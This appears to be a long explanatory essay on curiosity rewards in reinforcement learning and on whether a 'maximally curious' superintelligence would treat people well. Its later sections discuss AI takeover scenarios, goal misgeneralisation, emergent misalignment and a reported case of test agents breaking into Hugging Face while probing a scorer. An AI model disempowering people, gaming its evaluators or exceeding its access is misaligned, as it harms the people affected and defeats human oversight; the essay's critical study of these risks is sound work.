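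Novelty can also keep people at something much like a noisy TV. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, had people click through a network of images to find a goal five times. One action led to a set of 50 images where two of the three choices brought up another image at random. Participants knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the network was built so that in practice they could reach only one.

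The 57 people in the analysis could mostly find their way, and at the end 30 of them correctly drew the whole path toward the goal. Yet those whose goal was worth 2 francs kept returning to the random images, and their searches didn't get shorter from one round to the next. They had a reason to keep looking, since they knew better goals existed. But some people who had already found the 4-franc goal also spent time on the random images, although they couldn't earn more by exploring.

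Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted learning algorithms to these choices and found that a reward for novelty explained them better than one for information gain or surprise. They caution that their model, which has about 30 parameters, summarizes behavior and may not describe how people think. They note that participants were choosing new pictures, as if changing channels, rather than watching static.

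The results may differ because people had different goals. Novelty also predicted exploration best in an earlier study, *Novelty is not surprise*. That study suggests that seeking unfamiliar places makes sense when someone is looking for a reward in an unknown location. Someone trying to draw an accurate map might do better to seek uncertainty. The human evidence therefore shows that people can use learning progress, but not that it reliably protects them from distraction.

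### Forgetting, slow learning and trivia

An agent with a progress reward can earn the same reward twice if its model forgets. Suppose that learning about room A lowers the model's error there from 1 to 0.25, which earns the agent 0.75. The agent then goes to room B, and as the model learns about B, its error for A rises back to 1. When the agent returns to A, it can earn another 0.75 by relearning the room. The 1991 reward doesn't subtract anything for the forgetting, because it measures error only where the agent is. The critic's reward has the same problem, since a forgotten room has a high current error and a low expected final error.

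Some researchers deliberately reward increases in error as well. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024, *Why learning progress needs absolute values*) argue that an agent should return to a task when it starts to forget it or when the task changes. They recommend rewarding the absolute value of the change in error, so that getting worse counts as much as getting better. They cite an experiment in which people made exploratory choices 5% of the time in a stable task and 40% of the time a few trials after the task changed. But with absolute values, the agent in the example could earn 1.5 per cycle instead of 0.75 if the software also measures the error as room A is forgotten. Chartouny and colleagues acknowledge that learning progress has no standard formula and call for experiments that compare the alternatives.

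Progress rewards can also make an agent give up too soon. If a model needs thousands of examples before its error starts to fall, the early bonus is zero, just as it is for noise, and the agent may leave before learning begins. Schmidhuber accepts a version of this problem, since his agent gets bored with data that seem incompressible "given the experience so far".

Even if progress is measured perfectly, the reward doesn't depend on whether the knowledge is useful. If the error falls from 1 to 0, the total reward is 1, whether the agent has learned the way to the vest or the pattern on a wall. If the noisy TV played a long recording of static on a loop, every frame would be predictable in principle, and an agent with enough memory could earn a reward for memorizing the recording. The predictable half of Bhaskara and Wang's grid is similar, because its patterns all derive from one random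 string of bits. A reward for compression progress would discourage memorizing the static if the size of the compressor counted too, but the agent could still earn a reward by finding a simple rule in something useless.

Schmidhuber assumes that in realistic worlds, a better explanation of the past can only help an agent predict the future and solve its tasks. That may be true if the agent has unlimited time, but an agent with limited time can spend all of it learning things that are irrelevant to its tasks. In reply to a similar criticism, Chartouny and colleagues argue that learning progress can guide agents toward useful goals when it measures competence at those goals instead of prediction error. This works in systems that practice many tasks, but somebody or something still has to decide which goals are useful.

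## How curious agents treat danger and other agents

A curiosity reward does not depend on what happens to anyone else while the agent is learning, or on whether the knowledge is useful. The ICM's bonus is the distance between the predicted and the actual features of the next state. Another agent can raise the bonus by doing something unexpected, but no term in the formula measures how that agent fares. The same is true of RND, disagreement and learning progress.

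Suppose a curious agent shares a room with a second agent and finds two levers. One opens a door that the second agent wants to go through, and the other drops the second agent into a pit. If the curious agent's forward model is equally wrong about both results at first and learns both equally fast, both levers earn the same curiosity reward. The curious agent will pull each lever until it can predict the result, then lose interest. This reward gives it no reason to prefer or avoid harming the second agent.

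Pathak and colleagues mention other agents twice when they explain the ICM. One mention is the vehicle described earlier, which can affect the curious agent. The other groups agents with shadows and distractor objects, as things whose motion can be hard to predict and irrelevant to the curious agent's goals. Both times, the other agent matters only for its effect on the curious one.

### Killing and dodging in Super Mario Bros

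Pathak and colleagues' Mario agent learned to kill and dodge enemies, although it received no reward from the game for doing either. The researchers suggest that an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game, where its curiosity reward soon runs out, so it has to get past the enemies to reach anything new.

If an agent's only reward is a curiosity bonus, it treats an enemy as just an obstacle. Suppose the ground behind the enemy is worth 10 in future bonuses, and the discount factor is 0.99. If killing the enemy takes three steps and dodging it takes five, killing is worth $10 \times 0.99^3 \approx 9.70$ and dodging about 9.51, so the agent kills it. The agent would dodge if that were quicker. The enemy's survival matters only if it does things that the forward model can't predict, in which case it could be worth more alive than dead.

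Pathak and colleagues offer this only as one possible reason. Killing an enemy may also have earned its own bonus at first, because it changes the screen in an unfamiliar way. In both cases, the agent's behavior looks like self-preservation or aggression, but the reward contains no term for either.

### Death as a return to familiar screens

The Atari agents in the *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* avoided dying because it returned them to familiar screens. By dying, such an agent loses roughly the future bonuses it expects from its current position, minus those it expects from the opening screen. If these are 12 and 5, it loses 7. At the beginning of training, the opening screen is as unfamiliar as everything else, so the agent loses almost nothing. If it expects only 2 from its current position and 5 from the opening screen, it would gain 3 by dying and starting again.

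Losing a life can also earn a bonus directly. Burda and colleagues plotted the RND bonus over the first game of Montezuma's Revenge in which their agent picked up a torch, and matched many of the spikes to events in the game. Four of those spikes came when the agent lost a life, and eight when it narrowly escaped an enemy.

All of this depends on the agent starting again after it dies, which a real robot can't do if it destroys itself. If the designer ends the return when the robot is destroyed, the robot has a strong reason to be careful, because it would lose all its future bonuses. But if it trains in a simulator where the return continues after every crash, it may learn that crashing only wastes a little time.

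### Playing with dangerous objects

Burda and colleagues noticed that once their RND agent had collected all the game rewards it could get reliably, it often settled into a strange routine. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behavior in Pitfall!.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" tentatively suggests that dangerous situations are hard to get into and therefore rare in the agent's experience. They would also stay rare because the agent soon dies in them. If it has a 20% chance of dying at each step beside a skull, it lasts five steps on average, so each visit gives the predictor very little to train on. An agent can stand in a safe corridor for hundreds of steps, so the bonus there soon disappears.

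Burda and colleagues saw this behavior while watching the agent play, and they didn't test their explanation for it. The agent was also receiving the game's reward, so it wasn't acting on curiosity alone. Its extrinsic return stopped at the end of each game, which gave it some reason to survive. But the behavior is what one would expect from a bonus that is highest where the agent has the least experience, since danger is one reason an agent has little experience of a situation.

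### Two curious Pong players

The *Large-Scale Study* used the two-player Pong experiment described earlier to investigate how much of its agents' success at Atari games depended on the fixed strategies of the built-in opponents. Curious agents controlled both paddles, and the rallies grew longer until the emulator malfunctioned. The malfunction changed the colors on the screen, and the policy stopped working.

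The reward explains why the two players keep the ball in play without any concern for each other, though to an observer they seem to be cooperating. Both receive a bonus for failing to predict the same game, and a rally is harder to predict than the serve after a miss. Suppose each player receives 0.10 per step during a rally, and a miss leads to 20 steps of familiar play at 0.01 per step. A miss then reduces each player's total bonus by 1.8, and neither receives any reward for winning the point.

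The players weren't fully separate either. They shared the first layers of their network, and each action was a pair of moves, one for each paddle. If each paddle had three possible moves, the policy would choose among nine pairs. This is closer to one player controlling both paddles than to two separate players learning to cooperate.

Two other experiments from the study suggest that the behavior has little to do with having a partner. In ordinary Pong, the curious agent prolonged the game instead of learning to win, even though the built-in opponent was playing to win. In a simulated juggling task with one paddle, two balls and no other player, the curious agent learned to hit the balls when they came within reach.

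The formula implies several ways the rallies could end. Once the forward model could predict a rally as well as a serve, the players would lose no reward by missing. If every miss brought up a new picture that yielded a reward above 1.8, both players would do best to miss. If the players had separate feature spaces, a miss might be surprising to one and predictable to the other, so the first would try to end the rally while the second tried to continue it.

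Later methods for teams make more use of the other agents. *Wonder Wins Ways* (2025) adjusts each agent's curiosity according to what that agent infers about its peers, so that their unfamiliar behavior can guide its exploration. The adjustment still uses peers as a source of information about the task and doesn't measure whether they are better or worse off.

### Why thorough exploration ends in destruction

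The agents in these games could die and start again. Much of reinforcement learning theory similarly assumes ergodicity, meaning that an agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved what happens to a thorough explorer when ergodicity doesn't hold.

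Their agent acts forever in an environment that never restarts. This can be any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the researchers scale a policy's value so that 1 means the maximum reward at every future step.

An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between its value and the best value possible from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. The weak version requires only that the average gap over time shrink to zero. Both standards are modest because they don't count past mistakes. An agent at the bottom of a pit meets them if no policy could do better from there.

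The theorem also assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to 1. Under these assumptions, Cohen and colleagues prove that, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible if, from some time on, the agent never has a recognizable opportunity to bring it about with more than a negligible chance.

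If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose many abilities before it could no longer destroy itself. They point out that even a pen gives a person that ability. For weakly optimal agents, they prove a slightly weaker result, in which opportunities for self-destruction may continue but become too rare to make up a fixed share of the agent's time.

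The proof first shows that such an agent never permanently stops trying anything. Suppose it has pressed a red button ten times and never presses it again, although it passes the button infinitely often. A second environment could be identical to the real one until the eleventh press, and then give maximum reward forever. Everything the agent has seen fits both environments. In the second one, pressing the button again has a value of 1, while the agent's actual value stays below 1 by some margin. But an asymptotically optimal agent has to close that gap in every computable environment, including this one, so it must press the button again. The same argument applies after any number of presses.

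If each press has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving $n$ presses is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this bound is about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000 presses, and it approaches zero as the presses continue. The agent can survive only if it loses access to the button.

Cohen and colleagues focus on the agent's own destruction, but the theorem covers every event, including harm to others. An agent that keeps getting chances to burn down a neighbor's house will eventually do so unless those chances end.

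The result applies to three known agents, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, even in an environment that contains a heaven. BayesExp and Inq explore by seeking the largest expected information gain, which was one of the remedies for the noisy-TV problem but does not protect an agent from danger.

The theorem doesn't cover agents that use the ICM or RND, since neither bonus guarantees asymptotic optimality. It also concerns an infinite lifetime and gives no time by which the destruction will happen, so an agent that runs for a year may well survive.

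An agent can escape the result by ceasing to explore. AIXI, an idealized agent that maximizes expected reward given its beliefs about all computable environments, sometimes does this. Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a simplified agent that has two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a 50% belief that the second action will never give a reward, and its discount factor is 0.9. Trying the second action at the first step has an expected value of about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the value of another attempt is at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying it. It might miss a large reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider the behavior reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring.

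"Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent" introduces an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to let the mentor act when it expects to gain more information by doing so. The paper proves that Mentee's probability of deferring goes to zero over time, and that in the limit it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

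Mentee was tested in a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7% of its steps. However, the mentor protects Mentee only while Mentee explores, so a false belief could still lead it into a trap at other times.

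Cohen and colleagues compare this to childhood, when parents try to make sure that a child can recover from her mistakes, so that she might break an arm but not her neck. Pathak and colleagues similarly found that training on Level 1 of Mario first was useful, and suggest the reason may be that Level 1 is a safer place than Level 2 to learn to move, jump and kill enemies.

### Rewarding influence on others

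An engineer can make an agent take others into account by adding a term about them to its reward. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques and colleagues (2019) reward an agent for influencing what others do. The bonus measures how much the first agent's action changes a second agent's probabilities of taking each action. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the second agent's probabilities given what the first agent did and their average over everything the first agent might have done instead.

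Suppose one agent shouts half the time, and another runs whenever it hears a shout and otherwise stays put. The first agent earns an influence reward of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, whether it shouts or keeps quiet. The reward is the same whether the shout warns of a falling rock or threatens a beating, so influence is a poor measure of the other agent's welfare. Rewarding influence can lead to helpful signals if the other agents have reason to respond to them, but it rewards successful manipulation just as much.

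### Rewarding another agent's range of choices

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) reward a helper for the choices open to another agent, the leader, whose goal the helper doesn't know. They argue that most goals are easier to reach with more options, so giving the leader more options will usually help.

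They measure choice in three ways. The simplest is the number of states that the leader can reach within $n$ steps. The second is the entropy of the leader's state after $n$ steps, which also accounts for how likely each state is. If the leader is equally likely to end up in any of four places, the entropy is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, and it is zero if the leader can't move. The third is the entropy of the leader's next action, which is much easier to compute.

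In one small grid, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that kept a door open. With a long enough horizon $n$ and a high enough discount factor, the helper learned to stand there. In a game of tag, three helpers learned to protect the leader from pursuers, who caught it less often than when the helpers learned from the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because the leader's range of choices gives the helpers feedback at every step, while the leader is rarely caught.

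But the leader's choices are only a proxy for its welfare. In another grid, the apple was in a dead end, where the leader has few options. With a short horizon and a high discount factor, the helper blocked the entrance and kept the leader from the apple. A longer horizon prevented this, but the researchers acknowledge that such rewards offer no strict guarantees. With the third measure, a helper could also, in principle, increase its reward by keeping the leader undecided, because a leader that knows exactly where it wants to go has a low-entropy policy.

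Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use a related quantity called empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. If $A$ is a sequence of the person's actions and $S$ the state it leads to, the empowerment of the present state $s$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A \mid s)} I(A; S \mid s),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much knowing the actions reveals about the resulting state. If chance plays no part, this is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. The assistant's reward is its ordinary reward plus a constant times the person's empowerment.

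Du and colleagues compared an empowerment-based assistant with assistants that tried to infer a simulated person's goal. The person stood in the center of a grid world with a heavy block on each side, and the assistant could move the blocks.

| What the assistant did | Person reached the goal | Mean steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.6 |
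| Inferred the goal from two candidates, neither correct | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferred the goal from every possible cell | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increased the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside the block and gave no further clues. The empowerment agent never got stuck this way, but it was slower because it had no information about where the person was going.

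Du and colleagues also had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft at a marked site, with help from a software copilot that couldn't see the site. The copilot's bonus was the variance of the craft's final positions over ten random continuations, a rough substitute for empowerment. People landed successfully in 33% of attempts with this copilot and 17% with one without the bonus. They also rated their control of the craft higher (4.7 versus 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but this difference was not statistically significant.

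When the weight on the bonus was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, preventing the landing the pilot wanted. Hovering preserved the pilot's options because the craft could still go almost anywhere, whereas landing would have ended them.

The same conflict could arise outside games. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives the example of a family that decides to have a child. This leaves the parents with fewer places to go on vacation, but nobody would want an assistant to discourage them for that reason. The paper also warns that reversing the sign of the empowerment term is easy and would produce an agent that minimizes people's control over their lives.

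### People the assistant is not helping

An assistant may harm other people by helping its user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. This leaves the manager with more options and the rest of the team with fewer, even though the assistant doesn't intend to harm anyone.

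They measure this by comparing a bystander's empowerment under the trained assistant with its empowerment under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. They also prove a condition under which the bystander must lose empowerment. Some of the assistant's actions help the user but harm the bystander. Suppose the trained assistant takes 20 more of these than the reference assistant, after discounting, and each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.1. The bystander then loses at least 2 from these actions, and ends up worse off if its gains from other actions total less than 2.

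Yang and colleagues measured how often this happens by generating grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of these worlds, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. The simulated people followed fixed policies, so these figures don't account for how a real bystander might respond.

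## Would a highly curious AI be good to people?

The curious agents in video games treated other characters as obstacles or sources of surprise. The helpers that took someone else into account did so because their designers had added a reward term for it. Elon Musk thinks a superintelligent AI wouldn't need such a term if it were curious enough.

In a July 2023 talk on Twitter about xAI, his new AI company, Elon Musk argued that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). He thought that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting than humanity.

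The best case for expecting a highly curious AI to be good to people assumes that people will one day share the world with machines they can't control, so their future will depend on the machines' goals. A machine whose goal is to understand the universe has a reason, even if it isn't kind, to keep the most complicated things in it, and nobody has found anything more complicated than human societies. Keeping people would take few of its resources, since Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. If it killed them, it could never find out what they would have done next.

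For people to fare well under such a machine, four things have to be true:

- Training can produce an AI that values finding things out for its own sake.
- The AI finds people more interesting than anything it could put in their place.
- It preserves what it finds interesting.
- The people it preserves live well.

### Why Musk prefers curiosity to programmed morality

In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander quotes and answers two reasons Musk gave for not programming morality into an AI directly. The first is that somebody has to decide whose morality it will be. The second is the "Waluigi effect", named after the evil counterpart of the video-game character Luigi. On this theory, an AI that has learned what is good has also learned the opposite, and a small disturbance could turn it into that opposite.

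Alexander sympathizes with the first reason and finds it creepy to give an AI the morals of one particular culture. But anyone who makes an AI maximally curious also chooses its goal for everyone else, and can't undo the choice. Alexander would prefer an AI that follows orders, at least for now. Musk could order such an AI to be curious, and if it started vivisecting people, he could order it to stop.

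In February 2026, Musk told Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison on the podcast Cheeky Pint that people could not stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are. *Should you be afraid of Elon Musk?*, a Business Times reprint from The Economist, reports that he expects AI to leave everyone powerless in as little as five years. If he is right, an AI's obedience will protect people only temporarily, and its values will matter a great deal when that protection ends. That strengthens the case for choosing the values carefully, but it doesn't favor curiosity over any other value.

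Alexander saw little evidence for the Waluigi effect in 2023. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT very hard against Nazism, and the chatbot refused to praise Hitler rather than sometimes flipping. Later evidence supports Musk somewhat more. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. But if goals can flip, curiosity can too. Alexander imagines an AI that prefers boring moon dust to interesting cities and sterilizes Earth to get more of it.

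### Rewarding curiosity may produce a different goal

A curiosity bonus is part of the training process, and the trained policy doesn't contain it as a goal. Whether the system has a goal of gaining knowledge depends on what the network learned in training, which rewards influence only indirectly.

Suppose a company rewards an AI for discoveries that a panel of scientists finds surprising and can confirm. The AI could come to value knowledge, the panel's approval, or the reward signal itself. As long as the panel is watching and hard to fool, an AI with any of these goals would run the same experiments and receive the same rewards, so the rewards can't determine which goal it acquires. That depends on other things, such as which goal is easiest for the network to represent. The AI's behavior would differ between these goals only when it had a chance to mislead the panel.

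Alexander makes a similar argument about different versions of curiosity. He imagines an AI that passes every test of curiosity, uncovering Mayan cities in Guatemala and sending probes to the moons of Neptune. Several different goals would be consistent with this behavior.

| What the AI might really value | What it might do once it is powerful |
|---|---|
| Knowing the position of every atom in the solar system | Empty the solar system, so that there is nothing left to be unsure about |
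| Knowing about everything that already exists | Stop people from having children, who would only add complications |
| Being surrounded by complexity, as information theory measures it | Replace people with random noise |

The last row is a version of the noisy-TV problem in which the AI both makes and watches the television. Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have a superstimulus like this, which people would find dull but which scores higher than anything they care about. The earlier sections support his suspicion for prediction-error and novelty bonuses. Bonuses for information gain and learning progress don't reward endless noise, though they do reward learning trivia.

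Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think nobody can engineer exact desires into an AI. In the book's online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they point to xAI's chatbot, Grok. In July 2025, while it had instructions not to avoid well-substantiated politically incorrect claims, Grok made antisemitic accusations and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said it had been "too eager to please and be manipulated".

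The episode shows that xAI could not reliably predict what its instructions would do. It is weaker evidence about curiosity, because a few lines of instructions differ from a goal instilled by training, and nobody has reported that Grok had a curiosity reward. It also doesn't show that the task is impossible. The rats and monkeys described earlier show that evolution can produce real curiosity while selecting for something else, though nobody chose what those animals would be curious about.

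When Patel asked how xAI would make Grok truth-seeking, Musk mentioned sound axioms, tests against physical reality and "debuggers" that trace a mistake to its origin inside the network. A working rocket engine is good evidence that its designer understood engines, but little evidence of what the designer wanted. Patel raised this difficulty, noting that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries. Musk answered that working inside a system doesn't mean believing in it. That may be true, but it would make scientific success even weaker evidence of a mind's values.

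Musk told Patel that these were "only probabilities", and that trying to give an AI the right mission was better than not trying.

### More interesting than what?

When Musk argues that people are interesting, he usually compares them with rocks. He said on Cheeky Pint that Mars is kind of boring because it has "a bunch of rocks compared to Earth". But an AI powerful enough to remove people could turn their atoms into things other than rocks. Patel asked why it wouldn't prefer those things to people.

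Musk replied that scope matters as well as scale. He argued that getting rid of humanity would free only enough material to build slightly more robots, all much alike, while the information associated with humanity would be lost. This is a good answer to the fear that an AI would want ever more copies of itself. An AI would learn nothing from the last of a million identical robots, so one that wants knowledge should prefer a varied world.

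The answer is weaker if the AI can create variety itself. Patel mentioned a million different kinds of robot, and Alexander asks whether people are more interesting than intelligent lizards. After studying people for a thousand years, an AI might well find the lizards more interesting. It also might not be interested in the parts of human life that people value. Alexander suggests that if fingerprints turned out to be the least predictable thing about us and food culture could be predicted from a few taste receptors, the AI might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone sludge.

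Variety is also an argument for keeping a sample of people rather than everyone. From a random sample of 8 million people, a thousandth of humanity, an AI could estimate the share of all people who have a given trait, with a standard error of less than 0.02 percentage points. A larger sample would help it study rare traits and large institutions, but each additional person would add very little.

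### When interest runs out

Scientists have sometimes built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. According to Alexander, once they had their results, they went back to timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

A simple model shows how this could happen with people. Suppose they hold 100 units of information that an AI can learn, and the AI learns half of what remains each year. If the AI used the same resources for something else, it would learn 5 units a year.

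| Year | Learned from people | Learned from the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 | 5 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 5 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 5 |

In the fifth year, people yield less information than the alternative, so an AI that wants only information switches, even though it still has 6.25 units left to learn about people.

Musk's remark about the small number of extra robots is in effect an argument that 5 units a year is too high for the alternative. If people take up very few resources, those resources would yield very little elsewhere. But a lower yield delays the switch surprisingly little. Even at 0.001 units a year, one five-thousandth as much, the AI would switch in year 17 instead of year 5, because the yield from people keeps halving.

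A defender should instead dispute the assumption that the stock is fixed at 100 units. People write books, found religions and invent games, so there is always something new to learn about them. If they produce $n$ new units a year, the amount left to learn changes from $R$ to $R/2 + n$ each year. This amount settles at $2n$, and the AI then learns $n$ units a year from people indefinitely. With $n = 6$, the AI learns 50, 28, 17, 11.5 and 8.75 units in the first five years and never less than 6 in any later year, so it never switches. With $n = 3$, it switches in year 6, only a year later than before.

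So the defender has to show that people will keep producing more learnable information than the AI could get from the same resources in any other way. History makes it plausible that people will keep producing learnable information, since human culture shows no sign of running out of new ideas. It is harder to show that they will produce more than the alternatives would. An AI that understands people well will find each new religion or game less surprising, because it already knows the general pattern, and it will also get better at finding alternatives. And if it can raise $n$ by interfering, whether by funding the arts or by starting wars, it has a reason to interfere.

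Schmidhuber, whose 1991 agents were the first to earn rewards for learning progress, expects roughly what the table shows. In talks and interviews he has said that curious AIs will be fascinated by life, and by their own origins in human civilization, at least as long as they don't fully understand them. He expects most AIs to turn eventually to space, where there is far more matter and energy than on Earth. This is hopeful because AIs that lose interest in people would leave, but it assumes that they want nothing here. Alexander describes a case where that assumption fails, in which a bored AI takes the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

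### An agent that wants only knowledge

In 2011, the computer scientist Laurent Orseau described an agent whose only goal is to explore its world. In 2013, he worked with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter to extend it to worlds that involve chance. The agent is defined to seek knowledge, so it shows what pure curiosity would lead to if training could produce such curiosity.

The agent starts with a list of possible worlds and gives each world $\nu$ a probability $w(\nu)$. After a history $h$ of actions and observations, the probability is $w(\nu \mid h)$. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected information gain,

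$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\,\ln\frac{w(\nu \mid h)}{w(\nu)}\right],$$

over its whole future, up to some horizon. The environment gives it no reward at all.

Some of a knowledge-seeking agent's behavior is reassuring. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter show that it doesn't count noise as information. It also avoids inescapable traps, because it could learn nothing more inside one. In a 2011 paper, Mark Ring and Orseau considered agents that can tamper with their own senses. A reward-seeking agent would feed itself signals that look like reward. A knowledge-seeking agent would gain little from this, since it can already predict any signal it writes itself.

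None of this extends to people. They appear in the formula only as things that differ from one possible world to another. The expected gain also can't exceed the entropy of the agent's starting beliefs, $-\sum_\nu w(\nu)\ln w(\nu)$. Suppose the agent is certain about everything except how people make decisions, and considers eight theories equally likely. It can then learn at most 3 bits. Once it has learned them, every action is worth the same to it, so it would be as willing to get rid of people as to leave them alone.

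An agent that assigns some probability to every computable world has unlimited entropy and may never run out of things to learn. But the formula doesn't require it to study people, or to avoid harming them if it does. If a lethal experiment is expected to yield 2 bits of information and a harmless one 1.9, and the choice doesn't affect what the agent could learn later, it will run the lethal one.

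The last condition matters because killing someone usually affects what the agent could learn later. This is the most important point in Musk's favor. A patient knowledge-seeker will avoid destroying something it hasn't finished studying, just as an archaeologist leaves part of a site unexcavated for people with better methods. How far this protects people depends on whether the agent can get the same information without them.

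Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everybody, vaporize the originals because they were inconvenient, and run simulations. Many of the simulated people might be as crude as the citizens of the computer game SimCity, whose preferences are mostly about traffic. A defender of curious AI could reply that no simulation contains everything about the original, and that an AI can't know in advance which details will matter, so it has a reason to keep some of the originals. That reason weakens as the scans improve, and it doesn't require the AI to keep people free or comfortable.

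Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free people are "not a particularly efficient use of resources" for finding truths. People could still have some value to such an AI. The argument only requires that some other arrangement of the same matter would produce more truth, since a maximizer takes the better arrangement even when the difference is small. An AI that was curious only up to a point, or that also cared about other things, would not have to make that trade.

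### Being studied and being looked after

Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies seldom benefit from it. A highly curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or it might find both interesting and let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffers as a control group.

The control group has a historical precedent. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed 399 Black men with syphilis and 201 without it in and around Tuskegee, Alabama. Its doctors wanted to see how the untreated disease progressed, so they withheld penicillin even after it had become the standard treatment. They gave the men free meals and medical examinations. The doctors' interest in the men kept the study going until a newspaper report angered the public.

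Musk himself draws a comparison with chimpanzees. When Patel pointed out that humans are trying to understand the universe but are not helping chimpanzees to spread, Musk answered that people have created protected zones for them and have chosen not to exterminate them. Yet people also hunted chimpanzees, cleared their forests and used them in invasive medical experiments into the twenty-first century. People who care about chimpanzees did at least as much to create the reserves as people who are curious about them. An AI that was curious about people but did not care about them might experiment on them without protecting them.

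Some kinds of research require leaving the subject alone. A zoologist who wants to know how chimpanzees behave in the wild can't learn this by studying caged ones, and an AI that wanted to see how human civilization would develop on its own couldn't interfere with it. This is probably the best reason to expect a curious AI to leave people free. But a field biologist who won't disturb a troop of chimpanzees also won't treat the sick ones, and an AI with the same scruples would observe a famine without helping.

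An agent can do harm while finding something out, even without ill will. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a test seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. Nobody has reported that these agents had a curiosity bonus.

### Curiosity and concern in people

People who are curious about others are often kind to them, which may be why Musk's claim sounds plausible. If their curiosity caused the kindness, that would be some reason to expect the same in an AI.

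Curiosity and kindness go together slightly in people. In 2013, Todd Kashdan and colleagues used questionnaires, daily diaries and a laboratory task, and reported that more curious people were less aggressive. Personality research finds a similar link between two broader traits, openness to experience, which includes intellectual curiosity, and agreeableness, which includes compassion. In a large 2010 meta-analysis, Dimitri van der Linden and colleagues put the correlation at about 0.2. At that level, openness accounts for about 4% of the differences in how agreeable people are, so many curious people aren't especially kind.

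What people are curious about also matters. In 2007, Jordan Litman and Mark Pezzo developed a questionnaire on curiosity about other people and found that this curiosity had three parts: interest in how others feel, spying, and snooping. In experiments that Suzanne Oosterwijk published in 2017, participants chose to look at scenes of people involved in death, violence or harm more often than at neutral pictures. So Alexander's worry that an AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness has some basis in what people choose to look at.

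Correlations can't show whether curiosity produces concern, but experiments on empathy come closer. In a typical one, participants hear about a student who is struggling to support her younger brother and sister after their parents died. Researchers ask some participants to imagine how she feels, ask others to remain objective, and give the rest no instructions. In 2020, William McAuliffe and colleagues combined the results of many such experiments. They found that people asked to remain objective felt less concern than those given no instructions, while people asked to imagine the other person's feelings did not feel significantly more.

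These experiments manipulate attention rather than curiosity, and they measure what people say they feel, so they don't settle whether curiosity leads to care. But the results fit the idea that most people already have some concern for a person in distress, and that a detached, investigative attitude can reduce it. Taking a closer interest added little to that concern. An AI that had no concern to begin with would have none for curiosity to bring out.

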